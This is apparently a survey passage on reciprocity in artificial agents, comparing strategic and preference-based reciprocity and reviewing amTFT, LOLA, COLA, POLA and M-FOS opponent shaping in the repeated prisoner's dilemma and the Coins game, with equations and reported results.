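# Reciprocity as a learned strategy and as a built-in preference in AI agents

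## Two reasons to reciprocate, and the game used to compare them

Reciprocity is the practice of returning help for help and harm for harm. Biologists and economists use it to explain why unrelated individuals cooperate, and computer scientists have tried to make artificial agents reciprocate. These agents are programs that choose their own actions when dealing with other programs or people. By reciprocating, an agent may avoid being exploited, as it easily could be if it always cooperated, and still get the mutual gains it would miss if it never cooperated.

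An agent may reciprocate because cooperating now leads others to cooperate later, so that it earns more over the whole interaction. This is strategic reciprocity, and the agent's objective is selfish. An agent may instead have a reciprocity preference, meaning that its utility function (for a learning agent, its reward function) contains a term that rewards helping those who helped it and harming those who harmed it, regardless of any later gain. Experimental economists make much the same distinction under other names. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, contrast "instrumental" with "intrinsic" reciprocity, while Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, write of "reputation building" and "strong reciprocity".

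### The game

The standard setting for comparing the two is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each player starts with 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
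|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The numbers in the table are material payoffs, which come from the game itself before any preference term is added.

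*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this matrix to test language models. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 to test LOLA, its rule for learning agents. Adding 3 to each of those payoffs gives the matrix above, so an average of −1 a round in that paper's experiments corresponds to 2 a round here. The shift doesn't change how the choices compare.

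### Two agents with the same record

Players have no chance to reciprocate in a single round. In a repeated game, the same two players play round after round and can base their moves on what has happened so far. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. With δ at 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average. The mathematics hardly changes if δ is instead read as a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's.

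The best-known reciprocal strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times from the surviving code, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. But in a field of 272 strategies it finished outside the top 16, and 11 of those places went to strategies produced by machine training.

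Suppose two agents, S and P, both play tit-for-tat. S maximises its own material payoff and has settled on tit-for-tat because it earns the most against the partners S meets. P receives the same material payoff plus a bonus, say 1.5, in each round where it treats its partner as the partner last treated it. Over a hundred rounds against a steady cooperator, S and P produce identical records. If the partner defects once, each defects once in reply, so an observer who sees only these records cannot tell which agent is which.

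S and P act differently when they are told that the next round is the last. Suppose the partner has just cooperated. S earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and no rounds follow, so it defects. P gives up the same 1 if it cooperates, but it still does so because it gets 1.5 for reciprocating.

This can happen before the game is over, whenever returning a favour means giving up more than it will ever bring back. With δ at 0.2, the expected number of further rounds is 0.25, and S will not give up 1 now to protect gains that small. P will, but if cooperating meant giving up more than 1.5, the bonus would no longer make up for the loss and P would defect too.

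If the agents are anonymous and meet a stranger in every round, no partner can reward or punish S for its past moves, so S defects. P has no such reason to defect, but it no longer knows how its partner has behaved. P can still return the partner's move if the partner goes first and P sees what it did, but if both move at once, P has to guess what the partner will do.

Economists who study people constantly face this problem, because they cannot look up a person's utility function. Reuben and Suetens got around it by having the second mover in each pair, in their main treatment, decide in advance how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both in a round with more to come and in the last round. Reputation building and strong reciprocity call for the same response in three of these four cases and differ only when the first mover has cooperated in the last round. Reputation building made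 up 33% of the second movers' strategies and strong reciprocity 6%, while 44% were defection in all four cases. Only 30 second movers took part in this treatment, so the 6% amounts to about two people, but the gap is still wide. Cabral and colleagues reached a broadly similar conclusion with a different repeated game, although they also found that past kindness had a subtler effect.

In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had some subjects play a trust game without knowing that they would meet the same partner again, so they had no known future gain to consider. They also found that subjects anticipate instrumental reciprocity. These results do not rule out a preference for reciprocity. Fehr and Henrich point to a large body of experiments in which a substantial fraction of people repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous one-shot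 encounters, where they have nothing to gain later. People seem to have both motives, and a long repeated game is a poor way to measure either.

The designer of an artificial agent can usually tell more easily why it reciprocates, because its reward function is in the code. This is harder with language models. Tewolde and colleagues told six models released in 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single games, the newer models almost always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the average was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. When partners changed every round, it fell to 0.32 or lower, although the models could read their partners' past moves.

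This looks like strategic reciprocity, though rather clumsy, because in theory visible records can sustain cooperation among selfish players who keep changing partners. But the models were prompted to be selfish, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they would value without that instruction.

### When reciprocity is an equilibrium

For an agent like S, the best strategy depends on what the other player does. A best response to a strategy earns at least as much against it as any alternative. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

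Repeating the game adds more equilibria. If δ is large enough (at least one half, with these payoffs), no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating in every round. Two tit-for-tat players do cooperate in every round, so they are in equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains.

Against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat lead to the same moves and the same payoffs, so both are best responses. There is some confusion about this in the AI literature. For example, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate.

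The objection does hold under a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to remain a best response after any history, including histories the two strategies would never produce. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and each player then alternates between payoffs of 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 a round. If the other player had ignored the accident, both would have gone back to earning 2 a round.

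Tit-for-tat is also just one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if the players give the future enough weight, almost any average payoff can arise in some equilibrium, as long as the game can produce it and no player could guarantee itself more by acting alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between 0 and 1, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. In the usual proof, both players follow an agreed path of play under the threat that if either leaves it, the other will respond by defecting, possibly forever.

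Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of this for their own games, but they warn that permanent defection by everyone is still a subgame perfect equilibrium, because the best response to a player who will always defect is to always defect. Repetition makes reciprocity possible for selfish agents but does not guarantee that they will reciprocate.

The warning has practical force for agents that learn. A naive learner improves its own payoff by gradient steps, small changes in whatever direction raises the payoff fastest, and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected discounted payoff. At each step the first player updates

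θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where α is the size of the step. The other player's θ₂ enters as a constant. Nothing in the formula reflects the fact that the other player is learning as well, and will adjust to whatever the first player becomes. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners with a discount factor of 0.96, high enough for tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, and repeated the training 50 times. The learners finished with an average of 1.02 a round on the payoffs above, which is mutual defection in all but name.

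### Learned or built in: two questions in one

Reciprocal agents differ in two ways. The first is whether the agent's objective is material payoff alone or includes a preference for reciprocating. The second is whether the agent learned the behaviour or a designer wrote it down or worked it out. All four combinations exist, so dividing agents into those that learned to reciprocate and those with reciprocity built in confuses the two distinctions.

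Axelrod's tit-for-tat was a few lines of Fortran, written by hand on the argument that the rule benefits the player who follows it. Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted it to more complex games as approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in which the agent learns how to cooperate and how to defect, but the designers write the rule for switching between the two. LOLA agents have a selfish objective and no built-in reciprocal rule. They learn tit-for-tat because their learning takes into account how the other player will learn. Foerster and colleagues criticise earlier methods for coding reciprocity in directly, but they don't object to the selfish objective.

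Economists have written a preference for reciprocity into the utility function. *Testing Theories of Reciprocity* notes that both intentions and outcomes matter for reciprocity in the model of Falk and Fischbacher (2006). The theorist works out from the utility function how such a player would act. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces Reciprocators, agents that receive an intrinsic reward, on top of the game's payoff, for returning good or bad influence in kind. They learn tit-for-tat-like behaviour from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, so their reciprocity is learned behaviour based on a built-in preference.

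| | Designer writes or derives the behaviour | Agent learns the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish objective** | Tit-for-tat; approximate Markov tit-for-tat | LOLA |
| **Reciprocity preference** | Falk and Fischbacher's utility function | Reciprocators |

A hand-written rule such as tit-for-tat has no objective of its own, and it belongs in the selfish row only because its designer justifies it by its payoff. With the Reciprocators, the designers' reason is strategic but the agent's own reward is not. Zhou and colleagues chose the extra reward to raise the other learners' return from cooperating and so steer them towards it, but the agent is still rewarded for reciprocating even where doing so no longer serves that purpose.

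### Three tests

The first test is whether another player can exploit the agent, which means harming it to gain more than mutual cooperation would give. In the running game, that means gaining more than 2 a round. Against a tit-for-tat player, a permanent defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so over a long game it does worse than a cooperator. A cleverer opponent might exploit the way the agent learns, or what its reward function counts as a kindness.

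The second test shortens the horizon, either by lowering δ or by letting the players find out which round is the last. S and P should then begin to differ.

In the extreme case, an anonymous one-shot game, δ is zero and there is no record of the partner, so a selfish agent can gain nothing by reciprocating. An agent that still returns a stranger's cooperation may have a preference for reciprocating, or it may be following a habit it learned in longer games, where reciprocating benefited it.

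## Tit-for-tat assembled from learned policies

Tit-for-tat is easy to program for the prisoner's dilemma, where one move is labelled "cooperate" and the other "defect". Most situations have no such labels, and cooperating may take a long sequence of moves, none of which is cooperative in itself.

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a small game called Coins to study this problem. Two players, red and blue, move around a five-by-five grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. So a player who leaves the other's coin alone gives up 1 to spare the other a loss of 2, the same trade as in the running game. If both players grab every coin they can reach, each player's gains and losses cancel out on average. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*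 (2026) still uses the game, with the same grid and rewards.

In Coins, players step in one of four directions. A step to the left may take a player towards its own coin or its partner's, so an agent can't reciprocate just by copying its partner's steps. It has to know what cooperation looks like in this game and judge whether its partner is cooperating.

It also needs memory. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy, a rule giving the probability of each move in the current state of the game, but the state of the grid doesn't show who took whose coin earlier. Even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat.

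### How the agent works

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, first circulated in 2017, was approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' moves. The agent can practise in advance, but then plays one long game with an unknown partner.

The designers first train two pairs of policies through self-play, in which the learners practise against each other. Rewarding each learner with the sum of both players' payoffs produces a cooperative pair, and rewarding each with only its own payoff produces a selfish pair. In Coins, the cooperative policies pick up coins of their own colour, while the selfish ones pick up every coin. Each pair has one policy for each seat, so the agent also has a model of how a cooperative partner would move.

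When the real game starts, the agent follows its cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it checks what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If the partner did something else, the agent simulates the game forward from both moves, assuming that both players cooperate from then on, and compares the partner's payoffs. The difference is the debit:

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

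Here s is the state, a is the partner's actual move, a* is the cooperative move, and Q is the partner's expected discounted payoff when cooperation follows. The value of d is close to zero if the partner has taken another route to its own coin, and positive if it has gone after the agent's coin.

The agent adds up the debits in a running total, W. When W passes a threshold T, it switches to its selfish policy for k turns. It chooses k by simulation as well, as the smallest number for which

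V_C(s) − V_k(s) > αW

where V_C is the partner's expected payoff if both players cooperate from now on, and V_k is its payoff if both are selfish for k turns and then cooperate. The partner therefore loses more than α times what it gained. After the k turns the agent sets W back to zero and cooperates again.

The designers choose T and α. A higher T lets the agent overlook small errors in its estimates, but it also lets a partner take up to T without punishment. A higher α lengthens the punishment.

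### When cooperation becomes the partner's best response

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, if the policies and payoff estimates are exact and punishment can hurt enough, a selfish partner does best against amTFT by always following the cooperative policy. The reasoning is short when T is zero. Suppose the partner makes a move that gains it d and leads to state s′. The punishment starts one turn later, so the partner's total payoff changes by

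d − δ[V_C(s′) − V_k(s′)]

The agent has chosen k so that the bracket is larger than αd. If α is at least 1/δ, the change is negative and the partner would have done better to cooperate. But a suitable k exists only if

V_C(s′) − V_D(s′) > αd

where V_D is the partner's payoff if both players stay selfish for good. In words, losing cooperation forever must cost the partner more than α times anything it can gain by a single deviation, whatever state the game is in. The argument also assumes that while the agent is punishing it, the partner can do no better than to play selfishly too and then resume cooperating.

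In the running game, the partner gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 for each turn of mutual defection that follows. One turn of punishment is not enough, because the loss comes a round after the gain and so counts for less. Two turns are enough if δ is above about 0.62. The punishment has to get longer as δ falls towards one half, and at one half even permanent defection is no longer a strict deterrent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows the same trade-off between patience and length of punishment with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation once δ reaches one half, but tit-for-tat, which retaliates for one round, needs a δ of two thirds.

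The theorem concerns how an amTFT agent's partner should act. Two exact amTFT agents never provoke each other, so each gets what a constant cooperator would get, and each is therefore a best response to the other. A selfish designer who expects to meet amTFT has no reason to use a different agent.

### The experiments in Coins and Pong

Policies learned with neural networks are only approximate, so Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in a version of Pong where a player who scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2. The two players do best together by hitting the ball gently back and forth. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained many copies of the cooperative and selfish policies and matched each agent with partners it had not trained with.

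Each strategy received three scores. SelfMatch is what the strategy earns against itself. Safety is what it earns against a selfish player, minus what a selfish player earns against another selfish player, so a negative score is the amount lost by trying to cooperate. IncentC is how much more the partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by being selfish, which should be positive for a good reciprocator.

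The table gives the Coins results alongside Pong results from a follow-up paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). The follow-up reused the 18 pairs of Pong agents trained for the first paper.

| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
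| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Pong | Always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong | Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

In Coins, a partner of the unconditional cooperator earns 41 more by being selfish. With amTFT, the partner earns 33 more by cooperating, and two amTFT agents earn 93% of what two cooperators do. The results in Pong are similar, but the incentive to cooperate is small and two amTFT agents lose more of the benefit of cooperation. Since neither agent is trying to cheat, this is probably because they sometimes mistake cooperation for defection.

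False alarms also caused Grim Trigger to fail. This strategy cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. It works well in proofs, but two cooperative policies from separate training runs don't make exactly the same moves, and estimates of a move's value are noisy. Over a long game, some cooperative move will look like a defection, and Grim Trigger will never cooperate again. An amTFT agent makes the same mistake but returns to cooperating after k turns.

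In another test, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against a partner whose policy was fixed. The learner learned to exploit a cooperator but to cooperate with an amTFT agent. Similar naive learners end up defecting when they train together, but this one was right to treat its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It only had to discover that taking the partner's coins was followed by a period of low reward.

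### Weaknesses

An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after every punishment, whatever the partner did in the meantime, so a persistent defector can take advantage of it repeatedly. In the running game with k at 2, the defector gets 3 in one round and 1 in each of the next two. Its average of 1.67 is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, so this isn't exploitation in the sense used here. But the amTFT agent gets 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67, when it could have had 1 a round by always defecting. Ordinary tit-for-tat takes this loss only once. A larger k would reduce the average loss against a persistent defector, but it would also increase the loss from every false alarm.

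A second difficulty is that the agent has to run the simulations during play, see every move its partner makes, and know its partner's payoffs. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that long simulations made the debit so noisy that the agent often detected defections that had not happened. They replaced the simulated debit with a direct comparison of immediate rewards.

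In Peysakhovich and Lerer's own alternative, consequentialist conditional cooperation, the agent keeps the two trained policies but tracks only its own total reward so far instead of calculating a debit. It cooperates as long as this total is above what it would expect with a mostly cooperative partner. In ordinary Pong this did about as well as amTFT, with scores of 0, −4.6 and 3.3, and needed much less computation.

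The simpler agent has trouble when rewards depend heavily on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed Pong so that a player who conceded a point lost 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The expected loss is still 2, but a player may concede several points before it loses any reward. In games of 1,000 time steps, the simpler agent's Safety fell to −12.2 and its IncentC to −5.7, so its partners did better by being selfish. amTFT, which judges a move by its expected consequences, scored −3.1 and 2.5. But its SelfMatch was −3.6, closer to the −5.8 of two selfish players than to the −0.7 of two cooperators.

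The most basic weakness, I would argue in the designers' own terms, is the choice of what counts as cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich train the cooperative policy to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs. This is a natural choice in Coins, where both players are in the same position. In other games, the outcome with the highest total may favour one player, and well-meaning designers may disagree about whether that is fair.

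Stastny and colleagues built a version of Coins in which the most equal division did not give the highest total payoff. They trained some amTFT agents to maximise the total and others to accept a lower total for a more equal division. They scored cooperation on a scale where 0 is failure to cooperate and 1 is the best outcome by one of the two standards. Pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 or 0.95, depending on the standard. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped positions. In the low-scoring arrangement, the agents treated play that was fair by the other's standard as defection and punished it.

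The researchers then let an agent switch standards when its partner seemed to be following a different one. This raised the figure from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent ends up accepting the standard of a partner that refuses to switch, so designers have a reason to make their agents inflexible.

### Is this reciprocity learned?

Foerster and colleagues object that coding reciprocity in directly limits how widely amTFT applies. They are right that the agent did not learn its rule for switching between its two policies, since training never rewarded either policy for reciprocating. But it did learn the policies themselves, which would have been hard to write by hand.

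The reciprocity in amTFT comes from its rule for switching between the cooperative and selfish policies, rather than from a social preference. The cooperative policy's training reward counts the partner's payoff as much as the agent's own, however the partner behaves, and the selfish policy's reward ignores the partner's payoff. Neither policy is rewarded for returning good for good or harm for harm. The agent switches between them because doing so makes cooperation in the partner's interest, which benefits the agent.

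So amTFT counts as strategic reciprocity for the same reason as Axelrod's tit-for-tat, although the agent does not maximise its own payoff. When paired with an unconditional cooperator in Coins, it never takes its partner's coins, even though it could earn more by doing so.

### What later work kept

Later designers have mostly kept the running debit and tried to do without the rest. Zhou and colleagues adapted the debit into the "influence balance" behind the Reciprocators' extra reward, and dropped the pre-trained cooperative policy. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) applied the idea to learning itself. Their agents punish a partner whose learning departs from a course that would maximise a measure of joint welfare.

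In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) wanted agents that could match degrees of cooperation and deal with more than one partner. amTFT, by contrast, has only two settings. Their agents learned to reciprocate during play and did better than selfish learners in Coins, but the authors acknowledge that the agents did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Training a purely cooperative and a purely selfish policy beforehand seems worthwhile where designers can do it.

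*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent descendant, and it keeps the running total, the threshold and the fixed spell of punishment but does without that preparation. The agent never sees its partner's rewards, so it estimates them as the payoff it would get itself if the two players swapped moves. It learns one policy to maximize its own payoff plus this estimate, and another to maximize its own payoff minus the estimate. The second policy is more hostile than amTFT's selfish one, because it gives up some of the agent's own payoff to hurt the partner. The running total measures how much worse the agent is doing than it would expect to do with a partner as cooperative as itself.

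Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the two players a total of 6. Two PPO learners earned a total of 2. When the agent played only its cooperative policy, it earned 0.7 and the PPO learner earned 3.7. When it switched between policies, the total was 5.99, even if both players were learning from scratch. This test is stronger than Lerer and Peysakhovich's test with the selfish learner because neither player has to be fixed in advance.

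However, the designers set the length of the punishment by hand, so the agent no longer matches it to the partner's gain, and amTFT's theorem doesn't apply. Switching also helped less in a game where one player has to clean a river so that apples will grow for both. The total payoff was 16 with switching, 18 with the cooperative policy alone and 14 for two PPO learners, but with only five runs these differences are within the noise. The main problem in that game is dividing up the work, and punishing a partner does little to solve it.

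## Opponent shaping: reciprocity found by a selfish learner

In opponent shaping, the agent's objective is still its own payoff, but it takes into account that its partner is learning too. The agent doesn't follow a hand-written rule like amTFT's.

Naive learners show why this might help. Those that Foerster and colleagues trained ended up defecting, although tit-for-tat was also an equilibrium. A stripped-down version of the running game shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p if its partner has just cooperated and with probability q if its partner has just defected. The partner ignores the past and cooperates with probability x in every round. When the partner cooperates a little more often, it pays 1 for each extra act of cooperation, and it changes the agent's next move by p − q, which is worth 2δ(p − q) to it. If V₂ is the partner's discounted average payoff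 per round, then

∂V₂/∂x = −1 + 2δ(p − q)

Early in training, p and q are both around one half, so the slope is about −1 and the partner learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, where p is 1 and q is 0, the slope is 2δ − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate if δ is above one half.

But a naive agent has no reason to move towards tit-for-tat. It treats x as fixed, so cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and brings nothing back. The slope of its payoff is −δx for p and −δ(1 − x) for q, so the agent lowers both. Reciprocating benefits the agent only through the effect of p − q on the partner's learning, which the naive agent leaves out.

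### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent tries to maximise the payoff it will get after its partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), rather than its payoff against the partner's current policy. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The agent then differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, θ₁. They affect the last term in two ways, through the partner's step Δθ₂ and through ∂V₁/∂θ₂. Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect on the partner's step, which gives the update

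θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first two terms are the naive update. The third term multiplies how much the agent's payoff depends on the partner's policy by how much changing the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns.

In the stripped-down game, with p and q still equal, the partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. Each unit increase in p adds 2δ to the partner's slope, and each unit increase in q subtracts 2δ. The extra term therefore pushes p up and q down by 4δη each, before multiplying by α. With x at one half, the naive term pushes both down by δ/2. If η is above one eighth, p rises while q falls, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat. The extra term doesn't favour unconditional cooperation, because cooperating after a defection weakens the partner's reason to cooperate.

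The part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues drop would have the agent adjust to its partner's expected next step without trying to influence it. An older algorithm, LookAhead, does this, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that it results in unconditional defection. To learn reciprocity, the agent must also take into account that it can influence its partner's next step.

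### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues first circulated LOLA in 2017 and published it in 2018. Their agents remembered only the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so each policy had five probabilities: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Over 50 training runs with δ at 0.96, they reported a tit-for-tat frequency of 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The average return was −1.06 for LOLA agents and −1.98 for naive learners, or 1.94 and 1.02 on the payoffs used here.

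Some of the 20.8% may come from policies of constant defection, which agree with tit-for-tat after the partner has defected. A fifth of the naive pairs can't have cooperated, since their average return would then have been clearly higher.

These agents could calculate their payoffs and gradients exactly. When LOLA agents had to estimate them from sampled games, the frequency of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and the average return fell to 1.83. In a tournament against several older learning algorithms, the exact version of LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

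If LOLA beats naive learning by anticipating it, another agent might beat LOLA the same way. Foerster and colleagues tested this with a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes its partner is an ordinary LOLA agent. The table gives their results on the running game's payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner | Second-order LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
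| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

In the paper's own units, LOLA gets −1.28 when playing a naive learner, which gets −1.54. LOLA earns more than naive learning against every partner in the table, so a selfish designer would choose it over naive learning. Its advantage over its naive partner isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because LOLA still earns less than 2 and the naive learner does better than it would with another naive learner. Second-order LOLA earns 1.83 against LOLA, less than the 1.96 that ordinary LOLA earns, so going a level higher brought no gain.

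This is reassuring only about opponents that learn by following gradients. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary that searches more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA.

In the game of Coins, naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read their partner's policy parameters directly. When they had to estimate the parameters from the partner's moves, the figure fell to about 60%. Many different sets of neural network weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't tell from its partner's moves which set the partner has, and errors in the estimate carry over into the shaping term.

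### A partner that is also shaping

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents train together, both are wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this in *COLA*. An obvious remedy is to keep adding levels of anticipation, with each agent assuming that the other is one level below, but this doesn't always reach a point where another level makes no difference, and it needs higher and higher derivatives.

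COLA aims directly for the result that this process would reach if it converged. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two players' learning steps. They are consistent if

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α · ∂/∂θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

and the same holds with the players swapped. In words, each player's step is the best small step given the step that the other will actually take. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks to produce f₁ and f₂, by sampling many pairs of policies and reducing the gap between the two sides of the equations. They then use the trained networks to update the players' policies.

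In one simple test game with a large step size, the inconsistency score was 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, so adding levels made the inconsistency much worse. With a step size a tenth as large, sixth-order LOLA was almost perfectly consistent. COLA's score was close to zero at both step sizes.

But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the more consistent COLA agents, unlike LOLA agents, did not learn tit-for-tat, though they got close to the highest possible total payoff. A high total between two COLA agents is weak evidence of what either would do with a partner that defects. Willi and colleagues also showed that consistent learners can move away from stable points where learning ought to settle. LOLA has the same fault, and the result disproved the common explanation, suspected by earlier researchers, that LOLA's inconsistency was the cause.

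### The same policy written in different numbers

LOLA's updates also depend on how the designer represents a policy. A gradient step is a small change in parameters, and the same change can alter behaviour a lot in one network and hardly at all in another. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks of the same design different weights that produced the same policy. After a single LOLA update, their policies were very different.

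How a policy is represented can also determine whether LOLA agents learn to cooperate. In a version of the dilemma where agents remember one round, LOLA with tuned settings could always find tit-for-tat when five numbers represented the policy directly. Zhao and colleagues then mixed those five numbers with a reversible transformation. The agents could still express every policy they could before, but LOLA failed to find tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it failed when the gains from cooperation were small.

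Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. The agent looks for new parameters θ₁′ that maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β · D(π₁, π₁′)

Here π₁ and π₁′ are the agent's old and new policies, D measures how far apart their move probabilities are, and β sets the penalty for changing behaviour. The partner's new parameters, θ₂′, come from the same kind of calculation on the partner's side, so they depend on what the agent chooses. Every term depends only on how the players behave, so two ways of writing the same policy lead to the same new behaviour, as long as there is a single best solution.

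Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps, each of which may need new simulated games. They tested the approximation in a repeated dilemma where cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by about 0.33 and raised its partner's by about 0.67, a third of the amounts in the running game. The agents used neural network policies with memory of the whole game. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a constant defector, while LOLA agents often learned to always defect. POLA worked nearly as well when agents modelled the partner from its moves instead of reading its parameters. In Coins, played on a three-by-three grid, POLA agents again learned to cooperate conditionally, while LOLA agents soon learned to defect.

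These results make LOLA's original success look fragile. Even with the same selfish objective, game and assumption about its partner, the agent may fail to find reciprocity because its policy is represented differently.

### Shaping over a whole course of learning

LOLA and POLA look only a short way ahead into the partner's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that plans over many learning steps and does not require knowledge of the partner's algorithm. M-FOS treats the partner's training as a larger game in which each turn is a whole repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each turn, the partner updates its policy as usual, and the M-FOS agent chooses its own next policy. The agent's score is its total payoff over all the turns, so it can accept a poor result now if this leads the partner to learn behavior that raises the agent's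 later payoffs.

The agent learns to play the larger game by trial and error and doesn't need derivatives of the partner's learning rule. In the simple matrix games, it was given both players' latest policies and shaped its partner over 100 updates. In Coins, it used records of past play.

Two M-FOS agents can train together without the regress that COLA was meant to solve, because neither contains a formula for how the other learns. But this training is unstable, and its outcome depends heavily on where the agents start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Agents trained this way reciprocated and did better with each other than LOLA agents did.

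Whether M-FOS agents learn to reciprocate depends heavily on their training partners. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that agents trained against naive learners exploited them. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes this as the common outcome, with reciprocity arising when M-FOS agents train to shape each other. Both kinds of training use the same selfish objective. Reciprocity increases an agent's reward when its partner can shape it in return, and an agent that is better at shaping will take more reward from a partner that can't.

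### Shaping through the partner's action values

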